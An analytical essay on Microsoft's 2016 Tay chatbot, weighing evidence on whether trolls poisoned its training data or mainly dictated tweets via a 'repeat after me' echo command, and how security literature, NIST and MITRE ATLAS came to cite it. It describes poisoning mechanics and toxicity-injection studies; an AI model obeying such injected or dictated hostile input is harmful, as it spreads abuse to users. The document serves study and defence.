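# Microsoft's Tay as the standard example of training-data poisoning

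## What was Tay, and what happened in March 2016?

Tay was an experimental chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter and other messaging services on 23 March 2016. It was soon posting racist, antisemitic and misogynistic messages, and Microsoft took it offline after about 16 hours. Security researchers cite Tay as the standard real-world example of training-data poisoning, an attack that changes a system's later behaviour by corrupting the data it learns from. Whether the example fits depends on how Tay worked internally, and Microsoft has never published a technical account of that. The public record covers what Tay posted and what Microsoft said about it fairly well, but contains little about the cause.

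### The chatbot and its predecessor

Microsoft's Technology and Research group and its Bing search engine team built Tay. They aimed it at 18- to 24-year-olds in the United States and gave it the manner of a flippant 19-year-old. People could talk to it on Twitter, the messaging app Kik and Microsoft's group-chat app, GroupMe. It told jokes, gave horoscopes, played games and commented on pictures, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft launches its Tay AI chatbot for Twitter, Kik and GroupMe*.

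Tay's website gave only a few lines on how the developers made it. They started with anonymised public data, which they "modeled, cleaned and filtered", according to the site as quoted in OnMSFT's *Microsoft Research and Bing release Tay.ai*. A writing staff that included improvisational comedians supplied further material. Vanian (2016) noted on launch day, in *Microsoft Unveils Sarcastic Millennial Chat Bot Powered By Artificial Intelligence*, that Microsoft did not specify which AI techniques it used.

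The site also carried a slogan that the press repeated: "The more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets." Snopes (2016) quoted the rest of the sentence as "so the experience can be more personalized for you". Many readers took the slogan to mean that Tay changed as people talked to it. But Tay also kept a simple profile of each user, with details such as a nickname, a favourite food and a zip code, so "smarter" could have meant only that it remembered more about the person it was talking to, without changing for anyone else.

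Tay had a successful predecessor, XiaoIce (Chinese for "Little Ice"), which Microsoft released in China in May 2014. *From Eliza to XiaoIce* (Shum, He and Li, 2018) describes it as a virtual companion whose main job is to form an emotional bond with its users, and only secondarily to answer their questions. Its developers measured success by the number of conversational turns per session, and *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) reports an average of 23. By then XiaoIce had reached more than 660 million users in five countries.

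Microsoft's Chinese chatbot had fewer users in March 2016. Peter Lee, Microsoft's head of research, put the number at some 40 million in *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016), the company's apology for Tay. Vanian (2016), in *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*, reported that the bot had 40 million followers on the Chinese social network Weibo, of whom 15 million had chatted with it. Lee wrote that this experience had led the company to wonder whether such a bot would be "just as captivating in a radically different cultural environment", and Tay was its first attempt to find out.

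Vanian suggested that censorship had kept XiaoIce out of trouble, because it had learned its language from a heavily policed Chinese internet, where the authorities would probably have shut down anyone who tried to bait it. That is plausible, but it is a reporter's explanation and Microsoft never confirmed it.

### From launch to shutdown

Tay greeted the world in its first tweet on Wednesday 23 March. The early conversations were odd but mostly harmless. When asked who had created it, Tay credited a team of scientists in a Microsoft lab and called them "what u would call my parents". Then users, many of them from the anonymous message boards 4chan and 8chan, began steering it towards offensive subjects.

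When asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay replied that "it was made up" (New America, *The Perfect Tweetstorm*, 2019). Another tweet blamed George W. Bush for the attacks of 11 September 2001, praised Hitler, used a racist insult for the sitting president and called Donald Trump the only hope (Ingram, *Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile*, 2016). Tay also directed a sexual insult at the game developer Zoë Quinn, already the target of a long harassment campaign, and joined in the harassment of Anita Sarkeesian, a feminist critic of video games.

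Users dictated some of the offensive tweets with a "repeat after me" command that made Tay post whatever text they supplied. Tay produced others with little prompting. *Why Microsoft Accidentally Unleashed a Neo-Nazi Sexbot* (MIT Technology Review, 2016) describes an exchange in which the reporter only teased Tay for failing to choose between two pop singers, and Tay replied with a remark about rape.

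Tay signed off shortly after midnight on Thursday 24 March with a tweet telling "humans" that it needed sleep. It had been active for 16 hours and had sent more than 96,000 tweets, by New America's count, or about 100 a minute. The AI commentator Azeem Azhar suggested that Microsoft could have moderated Tay by hand for the first few days, though he accepted that this might have slowed its replies. At 100 tweets a minute, moderating by hand would have required a large staff or made replies much slower.

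Quartz's *Microsoft’s AI millennial chatbot became a racist jerk* reported that Microsoft deleted many of the offensive tweets and blocked users who had provoked them. By 31 March, Microsoft had closed the whole account to public view. The surviving evidence for claims about Tay therefore consists largely of screenshots and quotations in the press. People saved the tweets that shocked them most, and a screenshot of one tweet may not show what the user had typed beforehand.

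### What Microsoft admitted

Microsoft gave three explanations in two days, and they do not quite match.

In the first, an emailed statement, the company called Tay a machine learning project and said that "as it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate", adding that they reflected the kinds of interactions some people were having with it. This is the nearest Microsoft came to blaming the tweets on learning. In a second statement, printed in TechRadar's *Microsoft's chat bot is yanked offline*, it blamed "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills". Users can abuse a chatbot's skill at repeating phrases, for example, whether or not it learns anything from them.

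Lee apologised on Friday 25 March, writing that Microsoft was "deeply sorry". Lee said the team had built in "a lot of filtering", run user studies with diverse groups and stress-tested the bot before its release, but "a coordinated attack by a subset of people exploited a vulnerability in Tay". According to Lee, the team had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack". Lee took full responsibility for not foreseeing it and promised to bring Tay back only once the company could better anticipate malicious intent.

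Lee never named the vulnerability, and both Vanian and BBC's *Tay* remarked at the time that Lee had not elaborated. Lee also did not write that anyone had corrupted Tay's training data. The closest passage is a general statement that AI systems "feed off of both positive and negative interactions with people". This is compatible with poisoning, but also with a bot that simply answers abuse with abuse or repeats it on command.

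Accounts of Tay's filters also differ. Ingram wrote that Microsoft had apparently not put automated filters on specific terms such as racist labels. But Tay did have prepared responses for some sensitive subjects, including the death of Eric Garner, a Black man whom a New York police officer had put in a chokehold in 2014. Most likely, Tay had filters but they were patchy and did not adequately cover the Holocaust.

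Tay came back once, by mistake, on the morning of 30 March. The account began posting "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second, apparently in a loop with itself and several other accounts. *Microsoft’s Tay ‘AI’ Bot Returns, Disastrously* (Meyer, 2016) reports that the messages swamped the feeds of more than 200,000 followers. Tay also tweeted about smoking cannabis in front of the police. Microsoft made the account private and said it had "inadvertently activated" the bot during testing, according to The Independent's *TayTweets*. The loop looks like an ordinary software fault. The repeated sentence reads like a stock reply for users who type too quickly, and no report suggests that anyone had taught it to Tay.

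Microsoft never did restore Tay to the public. Later that year it released a successor called Zo, at first by invitation only.

### Learning from users, and poisoning

*Incident 6*, Tay's entry in the public AI Incident Database, lists "Twitter users' input" as the data that the system used or was trained on. That phrase covers both text that Tay answered and text that it learned from, and the case for calling the incident poisoning depends on distinguishing the two.

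A chatbot can relate to its users' messages in three ways:

- **A fixed system** does not learn from them at all. Its developers train it, release it and leave it as it is. It may still use the current conversation to work out a reply.
- **Periodic retraining** means that the developers store conversations and use them later to build a new version. Between versions the system is fixed.
- **Online learning** means that the system updates continually as new data arrive, while people are using it.

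Tay's privacy notice, quoted by Windows Central, allowed Microsoft to keep anonymised conversations for up to a year "to help improve the service". Periodic retraining would need stored conversations like these, but keeping them does not rule out online learning as well. In Microsoft's later writing on XiaoIce, Shum and colleagues said that a social chatbot should "continuously learn and improve from the interactions with users", but they were describing a general aim for such bots and gave no update schedule for Tay.

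The simplest form of online learning is a one-line rule:

w(t+1) = w(t) − η∇ℓ(w(t), z(t))

Here w(t) is the system's parameters after t updates, the numbers that determine how it behaves. z(t) is the data point that arrives at step t, which for a chatbot might be a user's message together with the message it answered. The loss ℓ measures how badly the system, with its current parameters, fits that data point. The gradient ∇ℓ is the direction of parameter change that increases the loss fastest, so the minus sign moves the parameters the opposite way, towards a better fit. The learning rate η is a small positive number that sets the size of the step, and setting it to zero gives a system that doesn't change.

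So after every message the system fits that message slightly better, whether the sender is friendly or malicious. A poisoner only has to supply some of the data points z(t), which anyone can do on an open platform by typing. They don't need to break into the computer, change w or know η.

A toy case shows how much this buys. Let w be a single number between 0 and 1, the bot's tendency to be hostile, and let each message be either friendly (z = 0) or hostile (z = 1). With the loss ℓ = ½(w − z)², the gradient is w − z and the rule becomes

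w(t+1) = (1 − η)w(t) + ηz(t)

Each update is a weighted average of the old tendency and the new message. Start at w = 0 with η = 0.01. After 100 hostile messages in a row, w has risen to 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.63. Another 100 messages, all friendly, bring it back down to about 0.23. If hostile messages are instead mixed at random into the traffic and make up a share p of it, w ends up hovering around p. A few trolls among many ordinary users would therefore achieve little, unless they post far more than everyone else or all at the same time, which is one reason why coordination would help an attacker. (Nobody outside Microsoft knows whether Tay contained anything like this rule. A bot can also learn without adjusting any parameters, by adding users' sentences to its response corpus, the collection of text from which it selects or composes replies. Poisoning works there too: the attacker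 contributes the sentences.)

Periodic retraining is open to the same attack, but the effect is delayed. The hostile messages stay in storage until the developers build the next version, so the developers have a chance to find and delete them first. A bot retrained once a month would show no effect on its first day, however many people tried to poison it.

Poisoning differs from an attack that only manipulates the current reply. The reply is f(w(t), x), where w(t) is the bot's parameters at time t and x is the message it is answering, along with whatever else it can see of the conversation. A poisoner changes w so that other people later get worse answers to innocent questions. Someone who manipulates the reply leaves w alone and picks an x that produces something terrible straight away. The echo command is a very pure example of manipulating the reply, because the bot posts the offensive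 sentence the user types and its parameters need not change.

The two attacks can produce identical screenshots on Twitter. To tell them apart, a tester would have to ask the bot the same neutral question before and after the attack, enough times to rule out chance, from an account that had taken no part in it. The test needs an uninvolved account because of those user profiles. If Tay had stored an abusive user's preferences and applied them only to that user, its later behaviour would not have changed for anyone else.

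## Did Tay learn from its users in real time?

Tay may have learned from its users in real time, but nobody has published good evidence that it did. No one is known to have tested Tay from an uninvolved account while it was online, so the evidence consists of old tweets, press reports and a few remarks by Microsoft staff. Users clearly dictated many of the worst tweets with the "repeat after me" command. Tay also posted offensive tweets that nobody had dictated, and the disagreement is about where those came from.

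### How one phrase would travel

At least four mechanisms could have put an offensive sentence into Tay's timeline. The echo command made Tay post a user's words back. The sentence might also have been in Tay's response corpus before launch. Tay might have stored what one user said and reused it only with that user. Or it might have added users' messages to a store of sentences, or to a model, that it used for everyone. Only this last mechanism counts as real-time poisoning, because only it could let one user corrupt what Tay said to another on the same day.

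A hypothetical example shows how the four differ. Suppose around noon user A tells Tay several times that "pigeons run the post office", and also uses the echo command to make Tay repeat the sentence. At three o'clock user B, who has never met A, asks Tay what it thinks of pigeons.

| How Tay works | What A gets | What B gets |
|---|---|---|
| Echo command only | The sentence, each time A dictates it | An ordinary reply |
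| Fixed response corpus | Ordinary replies to ordinary chat | An ordinary reply, unless the corpus already held the sentence at launch |
| Memory limited to one user | Later replies that bring up the post office | An ordinary reply |
| Store or model shared by all users | Later replies that may bring up the post office | Possibly A's sentence |

The sign of poisoning is therefore an unusual phrase that A planted and that Tay later sends to B unprompted. If A plants a slogan that people have tweeted for years, Tay might have learned it from the original corpus, and B's screenshot would look the same either way. Much of what the trolls fed Tay was old slogans, which makes it harder to work out what happened.

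Even a bot that pools its users' messages might rarely repeat one user's sentences to another. Suppose Tay picks at random among its stored sentences about pigeons, and that it had 20 at launch and user A added 5. When user B asks about pigeons, the chance of getting one of A's sentences is 5/25, or 20%. If ten strangers each ask once, there is about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) that none of them gets one. With 2,000 pigeon sentences at launch, B's chance falls to about 0.25%, and there is about a 78% chance that none of a hundred strangers would get one. Poisoning should therefore be easiest to spot on obscure subjects. On subjects people already tweet about constantly, such as Hitler or feminism, attackers would have to add a great many sentences before anyone noticed a difference.

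### What Microsoft's staff said

The people who knew how Tay worked said very little about it in public. BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* quoted one line from a pre-release interview with Microsoft researcher Kati London, "The more you talk to her the smarter she gets." Walker (2016), in *The Internet Turns a Chatbot Into a Nazi*, printed more of the sentence, which was about "how she can speak to you in a way that's more appropriate".

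Walker's conclusion that Tay drew on racist comments when replying to other people doesn't follow from London's remark. London's "you" is the person chatting, so the remark is as ambiguous as the website's slogan. Microsoft's launch text better fits the narrower reading, that Tay used what a person said only in replies to that person. Vanian reported from that text that Tay would record conversations to tailor its speech to specific people.

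The company's "as it learns" statement is better evidence, because it connects the inappropriate replies with learning. But Microsoft issued it within hours of the shutdown, perhaps before its engineers had worked out what went wrong, and Lee did not repeat the claim in his apology the next day. He wrote only that Microsoft had expected the AI to "get better and better" through more interaction, which is also consistent with periodic retraining.

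Lili Cheng directed FUSE Labs, the experimental group that developed Tay, according to an extract from a Fast Company profile on Microsoft's news site. Cheng ought therefore to have known more than almost anyone about whether Tay learned from its users. But Cheng's later comments are about people. In an interview quoted in Women of IxD's *Lili Cheng*, Cheng said the lesson was that "more thought needs to be given to the humans who use [bots]". That lesson would be just as sensible if Tay had learned nothing from its users, so it doesn't settle the question.

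Another person claimed inside knowledge in an anonymous comment on Exploring Possibility Space (2016), a blog by Russell Thomas. The commenter said they had worked on Tay in its early stages and had left Microsoft Research over its direction. They called Tay a search engine and compared its failure to a "googlebomb", a prank in which people publish many links with the same wording so that Google returns the page they want. Taken literally, the comparison supports poisoning, since a googlebomb changes an index that everybody shares, but the commenter may only have meant that Tay retrieved text without understanding it. Nobody has verified the comment, and someone who left early may not have known the version that Microsoft released.

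### What outsiders inferred

The most specific account of how Tay learned came from Dennis Mortensen, head of x.ai, a startup that offered an automated scheduling assistant. In Wired's *It's Your Fault Microsoft's Teen AI Turned Into Such a Jerk* (2016), Mortensen suggested that Tay used a "living corpus" that constantly took in new data, and that it "injected exact conversations you had with the chat bot as well". He reasoned that Microsoft wanted Tay to chat about topics like the weather and current events, which a static collection of text could not cover.

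This is a decent argument that Tay needed fresh data, but a much weaker one that the data came from users. A news feed or a search engine can also supply today's events, and the Bing team had helped to build Tay. According to a user's copy of the bot's website text on Product Hunt, Tay might use people's data "to search on your behalf". Mortensen had no inside knowledge, and the Wired article called the idea only likely and described finding out exactly what went wrong as "near-impossible".

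Kristian Hammond, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, sounded more certain in MIT Technology Review's *How to Fix Microsoft’s Offensive Chatbot*, writing that Microsoft had designed Tay to work users' text into both personal replies and tweets. Hammond objected to calling this "learning", since the process amounted to "recording, slicing, and reassembling strings of words". The objection hardly matters for poisoning, because an attacker can corrupt a shared pool of sentences whatever the process is called. But Hammond gave no source for this account of Tay's design, and ended by hoping that Tay would one day explain where each of its tweets came from.

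BuzzFeed News made the strongest claim, that trolls had used the echo command to teach Tay hate speech until it produced such remarks on its own. Its main example suggests otherwise. When a user tried to goad Tay into an antisemitic remark, Tay declined to comment. The user then succeeded with the echo command. If earlier abuse had already turned Tay antisemitic, the goading might have been enough.

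Alex Kantrowitz, who wrote the article, described the same pattern a few days later in NPR's *Internet Trolls Turn A Computer Into A Nazi* (2016). He said people grew frustrated with trying to get bigoted answers out of Tay, so they had it repeat after them. One refusal is weak evidence, though, because a filter might have blocked that subject regardless of what Tay had learned.

### The dictated tweets

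The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) describes a search through more than 96,000 of Tay's tweets, which showed that many of the nastiest were copies of users' words. The article gives no count of these copies, and it reports that some of Tay's stranger remarks were unprompted.

Thomas, then a doctoral student in computational social science at George Mason University, compiled a timeline from tweets and 4chan threads. The first thread about Tay on 4chan's politics board opened at 11:00 on 23 March. For nearly six hours people amused themselves by baiting the bot more or less at random, but Thomas judged that they had not corrupted it. At about 16:50 a Twitter user found the echo command by accident. By 16:55 someone had posted instructions on 4chan, with a demonstration.

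If that is right, it weakens the case that Tay learned in real time, because six hours of abuse should have changed the replies of a bot that learned quickly. However, Thomas relied on examples rather than comparing Tay's replies to the same questions early and late in the afternoon.

In the original post on Exploring Possibility Space, Thomas described the dictation as poisoning, arguing that dictated text entered Tay's language system, where Tay could reuse and remix it in later conversations. Thomas withdrew this claim in a note later the same day, after searching for cases where Tay reused dictated text and finding none. Tay seemed to repeat the words once, on command, and trolls then spread the screenshots.

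This search looked for the signature of poisoning, and it was the closest anyone came to testing for it in public. But the search was quick and its size wasn't stated, and Microsoft was deleting the tweets most worth finding. Reuse could also have been real but rare enough to miss. The result counts somewhat against shared learning but cannot rule it out.

Davi Ottenheimer, a security specialist whose findings had prompted Thomas to investigate, described in flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* (2016) how attackers hid that they had dictated Tay's words. They took a screenshot of only Tay's final tweet, so that Tay appeared to have come up with the remark itself. Ottenheimer advised readers to demand the whole thread behind every shocking tweet.

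Ottenheimer reported analysing "tens of thousands" of tweets and finding that dictation was "almost always" the cause of the abuse. Nobody can check that finding, because Ottenheimer published only what the post calls a small non-random sample. The post also concludes that the abuse had nothing to do with learning, which goes too far even if the finding is right, because Tay could have picked up the remaining offensive tweets from its users.

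Ottenheimer cited Thomas's work as scientific proof, including a second post from Exploring Possibility Space, *Microsoft #TAYFAIL Smoking Gun* (2016). In that post, Thomas traced the echo command to ALICE, a free chatbot whose developers write rules that match a phrase and return a reply. A public copy of ALICE's rules, descended from a 2001 version, had entries for both "repeat after me" and "repeat this". Thomas inferred that Microsoft had used ALICE or something similar for Tay's rule-based behaviour and had forgotten to remove the echo rule.

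The details don't fit the theory well. In that copy, the reply to "repeat after me" is a refusal to play word games. When Thomas typed the phrase into a live version of ALICE, it returned three dots. Only "repeat this" produced an echo. Neither version obeyed the command that Tay obeyed, so the theory holds only if someone changed the rule. An echo rule is also easy to write from scratch, and Microsoft may have wanted one, since Kantrowitz told NPR that the company had programmed it as a game.

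Thomas is more convincing on the narrower point that the command was a hand-written rule, not something Tay had learned from conversation. A chatbot that composes loose, chatty replies would be unlikely to learn to follow one instruction exactly. But neither Thomas nor Ottenheimer saw Tay's code, and Thomas said so in the first post.

### The tweets nobody dictated

Tay's best-known undictated remark came in an otherwise dull conversation, when a user asked whether the British comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist. Tay answered, "ricky gervais learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". The Guardian highlighted the reply at the time. The Verge also cited it as an example of a remark that no user had dictated, then suggested that some of the bad things people told Tay were "sinking in".

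Thomas found the thread in Google's cache and confirmed that no echo command came before the reply, but still read the reply as ordinary text generated from a large corpus in which Hitler, totalitarianism and atheism often appear together. Thomas suggested that if someone had asked whether Gervais was a Christian, the same system might have answered that Gervais had learned religion from Jesus, the inventor of Christianity.

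Thomas's reading seems better. The reply takes its subject from the question and adds an association that was common in online arguments about religion long before Tay. Showing that Tay learned it that day would require an earlier message in which another user told it something similar, and no one has produced one. But Tay had talked to thousands of people by then, many of them about Hitler, and the wording of the reply doesn't rule out that one of them supplied part of it.

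The other opinions that Tay wasn't told to repeat contradicted each other. The Verge found that within 15 hours Tay called feminism a "cult" and a "cancer" and also tweeted "i love feminism now". When people sent it the name Bruce Jenner, Tay sometimes praised Caitlyn Jenner as a hero and sometimes denied that she was a real woman. A bot that draws on a large collection of tweets by people who disagree would contradict itself like this without learning anything. A bot that was adding trolls' messages to its collection would also contradict itself, but its hostile replies should become more common as the day goes on. The Verge gave no times for the tweets, so we can't tell from its examples whether they did.

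Tay made some offensive posts without repeating users' words or learning from them. It could circle a face in a photo and add a caption, and users sent it pictures of Hitler. On NPR, Kantrowitz described one result, a picture of Hitler with the words "swag alert". Stephen Merity, a machine learning researcher, pointed out in *TayAndYou* that this feature had only a small number of captions. Anyone could keep sending pictures until one of the captions looked terrible with the picture.

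Merity mainly argued that Tay was toxic before its public launch. He showed that one of its witty replies duplicated a response from a month earlier, well before the launch, so users could not have taught it that reply on the day. He expected that most of the clever or offensive replies that attracted attention were near-copies of older text, and thought it entirely possible that Tay did no online learning at all.

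Merity demonstrated this with only one duplicate, however, and it was a witty tweet, not a hateful one. He also admitted he was speculating when he described the model as a neural network that generates replies word by word. The duplicate is good evidence that Tay sometimes reproduced old text, and it makes the old corpus a plausible source for offensive tweets that users didn't dictate. Merity called this training data "poisoned", but he meant that Microsoft had collected ugly material from the internet and failed to clean it, not that an attacker had planted it.

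Bots that really did learn from strangers existed before Tay, and people had already spoiled some of them. In Anthony Garvan's 2014 game Bot or Not?, players guessed whether they were chatting with a person or a bot that learned from its earlier conversations. The bot started to go wrong after the game became popular on Reddit, according to NDTV's *Not Just Microsoft's Tay*.

Thomas quoted another case from the forum Hacker News that shows what proof would look like. A developer's chatbot turned "casually racist" a day or two after going live. The developer read the logs and traced the change to one particularly vitriolic user. Months later, the bot still occasionally made racist remarks. Microsoft could in principle have checked whatever Tay conversations it kept in the same way, but it has never published any logs.

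## How did Tay become the standard example of poisoning?

Security researchers had been studying poisoning for about ten years when Microsoft released Tay, but they had few real cases and no famous ones. From 2017 on, surveys, a legal paper and US government guidance cited Tay as proof that poisoning happens outside the laboratory. Their sources are mostly press articles and Microsoft's apology, and none of them could cite a technical account of how Tay learned.

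### Poisoning before Tay

*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a survey of attacks on machine learning, dated the earliest poisoning attacks to between 2006 and 2010. These attacks targeted security programs, which have to keep learning because spammers and malware writers keep changing their methods.

Newsome and colleagues misled software that generates malware signatures, the patterns antivirus programs use to recognise malicious code. Nelson and colleagues attacked spam filters with spam that contained ordinary words. A filter trained on these messages learned to associate those words with spam and then blocked legitimate email. In their 2008 experiments, an attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make the SpamBayes filter useless. Rubinstein and colleagues attacked a detector that learns what normal network traffic looks like and flags anything unusual. They added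 junk traffic to the training data, which widened the range that the detector treated as normal.

Later researchers wrote such attacks as an optimisation problem. In simplified form, the attacker chooses a set of poisoned examples P so as to

maximise L(V, w*), where w* is the w that minimises L(D ∪ P, w)

Here D is the clean training data, w* is the set of parameters that training produces from D and P together, V is separate clean data for scoring the result, and L is the loss, which measures how badly the system does. The attacker wants the system to learn as well as it can from the corrupted data and then do as badly as possible on clean data. Solving this takes a lot of computation because the attacker has to work out the result of training again for each candidate P.

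The formula also shows that measuring poisoning requires the planted data and the model's scores on the same clean test when trained with and without that data. Biggio and Roli demonstrated this on a handwritten-digit classifier, using 200 clean training images and 2,000 test images. Nobody outside Microsoft knows D, P or w* for Tay.

### A famous case

Immediately after recounting the history of laboratory attacks, Biggio and Roli warned readers not to treat poisoning as "an academic exercise in vitro". Their first example was Tay, which they said had turned racist and offensive "after being poisoned". Their footnote cites a Wired article from February 2017, almost a year after Microsoft shut Tay down.

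Their next example was an accusation that the antivirus company Kaspersky Lab had poisoned its competitors' products by submitting misleading files to VirusTotal, a shared malware-scanning service. They noted that Kaspersky denied it, but they included no similar caution about Tay, probably because Tay's offensive tweets were public and undisputed. The tweets show that something went wrong, but not that anyone had corrupted the training data.

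By 2020, Tay seems to have influenced what companies worried about. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed 28 organisations about attacks on their machine learning systems. When asked which attack would affect them most, 10 organisations chose poisoning, the most common answer, and 6 chose model stealing. (The published votes add up to 29, although each organisation could pick only one.) The researchers suggested that poisoning came first "perhaps because of the cultural significance of Tay". One financial technology company said it worried about an "inappropriate recommendation like attack on Tay". Only 5 of the 28 organisations claimed a working knowledge of such attacks, so a well-known news story could easily have swayed the others.

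This survey's eight authors all worked at Microsoft, and they also stated as fact that a poisoning attack had compromised Tay. The only source on Tay in their references is Peter Lee's public apology. They might also have had information from colleagues, but they didn't claim to.

### What the later citations rest on

The phrase "the canonical example" comes from Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues (2020), in *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research*. They wrote that Tay used its interactions with users as training data and that trolls exploited this feedback channel. Their footnote quotes Lee's apology, but the quoted passage mentions only "a vulnerability in Tay". It doesn't support the claim that Tay trained on those interactions, which is what would make the case one of poisoning.

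In that paper the label has legal consequences, because the authors asked which attacks might violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. They concluded that poisoning probably counts as intentionally damaging a computer, since it impairs the system's integrity. They thought evasion, in which the attacker only words a query to get a wrong answer, probably does not. They didn't discuss the echo command, but by the same reasoning a troll who used it to dictate a tweet would have a much better defence than one who corrupted Tay's training data.

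*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) cited Tay as evidence that attackers already carry out poisoning in practice. It said that Microsoft had designed Tay to learn language from users and that Tay "instead learned offensive statements". Its source is a Guardian article of 26 March 2016 about Microsoft's apology, so this citation also leads back to Lee. The paper added that poisoning was industry's largest concern about machine learning. The Microsoft interviewers had found the same and tentatively attributed it to Tay's fame, so Tay may have supported the case for taking poisoning seriously both as an example of an attack and by raising industry's concern.

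Tay also poorly fits the definitions used by Cinà and colleagues, who divided poisoning into three kinds and defined each by the classification errors it causes. A chatbot doesn't sort anything into classes, so Tay would be an atypical example even if trolls had poisoned it.

Another of their examples has better evidence. Extremists submitted pictures of portable ovens on wheels, labelled "Jewish baby strollers", to corrupt Google's image search. Few people would have chosen that label by accident, so its appearance in search results points to the extremists. They may have corrupted a search index rather than a trained model, but outsiders could at least see the planted data in the results. No one has found an equally distinctive phrase in Tay's tweets.

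Three papers from 2025 show how loosely authors now use the example:

- *Decoding the Black Box* (2025) blames Tay's failure on a lack of safeguards "against data poisoning and adversarial inputs", which leaves open which of the two happened. It cites a 2016 article by Hern.
- *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) discusses Tay under the heading "Data Poisoning", but attributes the offensive tweets only to "interactions with troll users". It cites a 2016 article by Victor.
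- *Chatbot Deployment Considerations for Application-Agnostic Human-Machine Dialogues* (2025) goes furthest, with the claim that Tay began training on users' messages. Two of its four main examples are poor evidence for that. One is the "swag alert" caption, which came from a photo feature with a small set of captions. The other is the tweet about smoking cannabis, which Tay posted when Microsoft switched it back on by mistake a week later.

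The most authoritative citation is in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It acknowledges that poisoning is difficult in the real world because the attacker needs some control over training. It then gives Tay as its first example of a real attack and states that Tay "was updated in real-time based on user interactions". Microsoft never said anything that definite in public. The taxonomy's source is *Building Trustworthy AI* (2024), a general report on data poisoning that the security company Nisos published eight years after Tay was shut down.

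NIST's other examples are less famous but probably better. Attackers sent millions of emails to try to corrupt Gmail's spam filter, and someone submitted altered samples of a ransomware family to VirusTotal so that it would misclassify them. Such systems have to update continually on the data they receive, so the link between the attacker's data and the system's behaviour is much less speculative than in Tay's case.

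These citations also aren't independent. Biggio, Roli and Alina Oprea all co-wrote *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, and Oprea later co-wrote the NIST taxonomy. Siva Kumar was the lead author of both 2020 papers. The example is still in use. In July 2026, the Israeli national security think tank INSS put Tay first in a chapter on prominent real-world cases (INSS, 2026).

### The MITRE ATLAS entry

The Microsoft interview survey had called for a public catalogue of attacks on machine learning, preferably as an extension of the one that the non-profit MITRE already ran for ordinary cyberattacks. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020) is such a catalogue. Its entry "Tay Poisoning" dates from October 2020 and breaks the incident into four steps:

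1. Attackers could reach Tay through Twitter messages. Nobody disputes this.
2. Tay used its conversations on Twitter as training data, and a coordinated group exploited this feedback loop. Tay's privacy notice left room for periodic retraining, but for the attack to work within 16 hours, Tay would have had to learn from the conversations the same day.
3. By repeatedly using racist language, the attackers skewed Tay's dataset, and they did so through the echo command. MITRE classes this step as "persistence", a category for techniques that give an attacker a lasting foothold. But an echoed tweet leaves nothing lasting in the system unless Tay also stored the text and reused it. Russell Thomas had made the same claim in 2016 and withdrawn it within a day.
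4. Tay learned to produce offensive material and repeated it, unprompted, to innocent users. This is the only step that would distinguish poisoning from dictation, and the entry gives no example of it.

An early draft of the entry, in a document headed *Case Studies Page*, is shorter and vaguer and cites only Microsoft's apology. The current version adds three sources, including IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft’s Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019).

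| | Early draft | July 2026 release |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Microsoft's apology | The apology, two public databases and IEEE Spectrum |
| Reporter | None named | Microsoft |
| Attackers | Average users of Twitter | 4chan users |
| Method | Coordinated abuse of the feedback loop | The same, through the echo command |
| Result | More offensive output | Offensive output repeated unprompted to innocent users |

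The last step in MITRE's account closely follows the IEEE Spectrum article. According to IEEE Spectrum, Tay "internalized" some of the trolls' language and used it "unprompted", for instance when a user "innocently asked" whether Ricky Gervais was an atheist. MITRE wrote of Tay's "internalization" of the language, which Tay "unpromptedly repeated" to "innocent users". Both opening summaries also contrast Tay with earlier chatbots that followed "pre-programmed" scripts.

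MITRE's catalogue makes a general statement about innocent users but leaves out the Gervais reply, the cited article's only example of this learning. Readers of the catalogue therefore can't tell that the example is weak support, because Tay may well have drawn the remark from its original corpus.

The MITRE entry also makes a causal claim that the IEEE Spectrum article does not. The article described the echo command first, then turned to Tay's capacity to learn with the words "But more than this", treating the two as separate problems. MITRE wrote that the attackers used the echo command to poison the dataset. This is more specific than the early draft, but no public evidence supports the connection.

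The entry lists Microsoft as the "reporter", which deserves some weight. If the company's security staff supplied or approved the account, they could have checked it more easily than any outsider. Microsoft has also not publicly corrected the entry in about six years. But the catalogue's reporter field may simply name whoever disclosed an incident, and Microsoft disclosed this one by apologising for it. The entry contains no logs, description of the model or other detail that only an insider could have known, and everything it adds to the early draft had appeared in the press. The listing is modest evidence that people at Microsoft believed Tay was poisoned, and much weaker evidence that anyone there had checked.

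### Experiments that measured poisoning

Researchers have since tested the kinds of attack that Tay supposedly suffered. Wang and Chaudhuri's *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* (2018) was an early theoretical treatment of systems that learn from a stream of data, whereas most earlier work had assumed a fixed dataset. Wang and Chaudhuri distinguished an attacker who cares only about the system's final state from one who wants it to misbehave throughout the stream. Tay's trolls would have been the second kind, but the paper dealt with classifiers, not chatbots.

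The closest experiments to Tay are in *A First Look at Toxicity Injection Attacks on Open-domain Chatbots* (2023), by Weeks, Cheruvu and colleagues, which studied chatbots that developers periodically retrain on recent conversations with users. Software agents driven by language models posed as users and added toxic language to those conversations, which then became training data. The attackers could control how toxic the chatbot became and could make it toxic only in reply to certain kinds of query. Several existing defences were much less effective against attackers who adapted to them.

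So people can poison a chatbot by talking to it, if it trains on what they say. This makes the usual story about Tay more plausible, but it doesn't show that Tay trained on its conversations. The effect in these experiments also appears only after a round of retraining, and Tay was public for just 16 hours.

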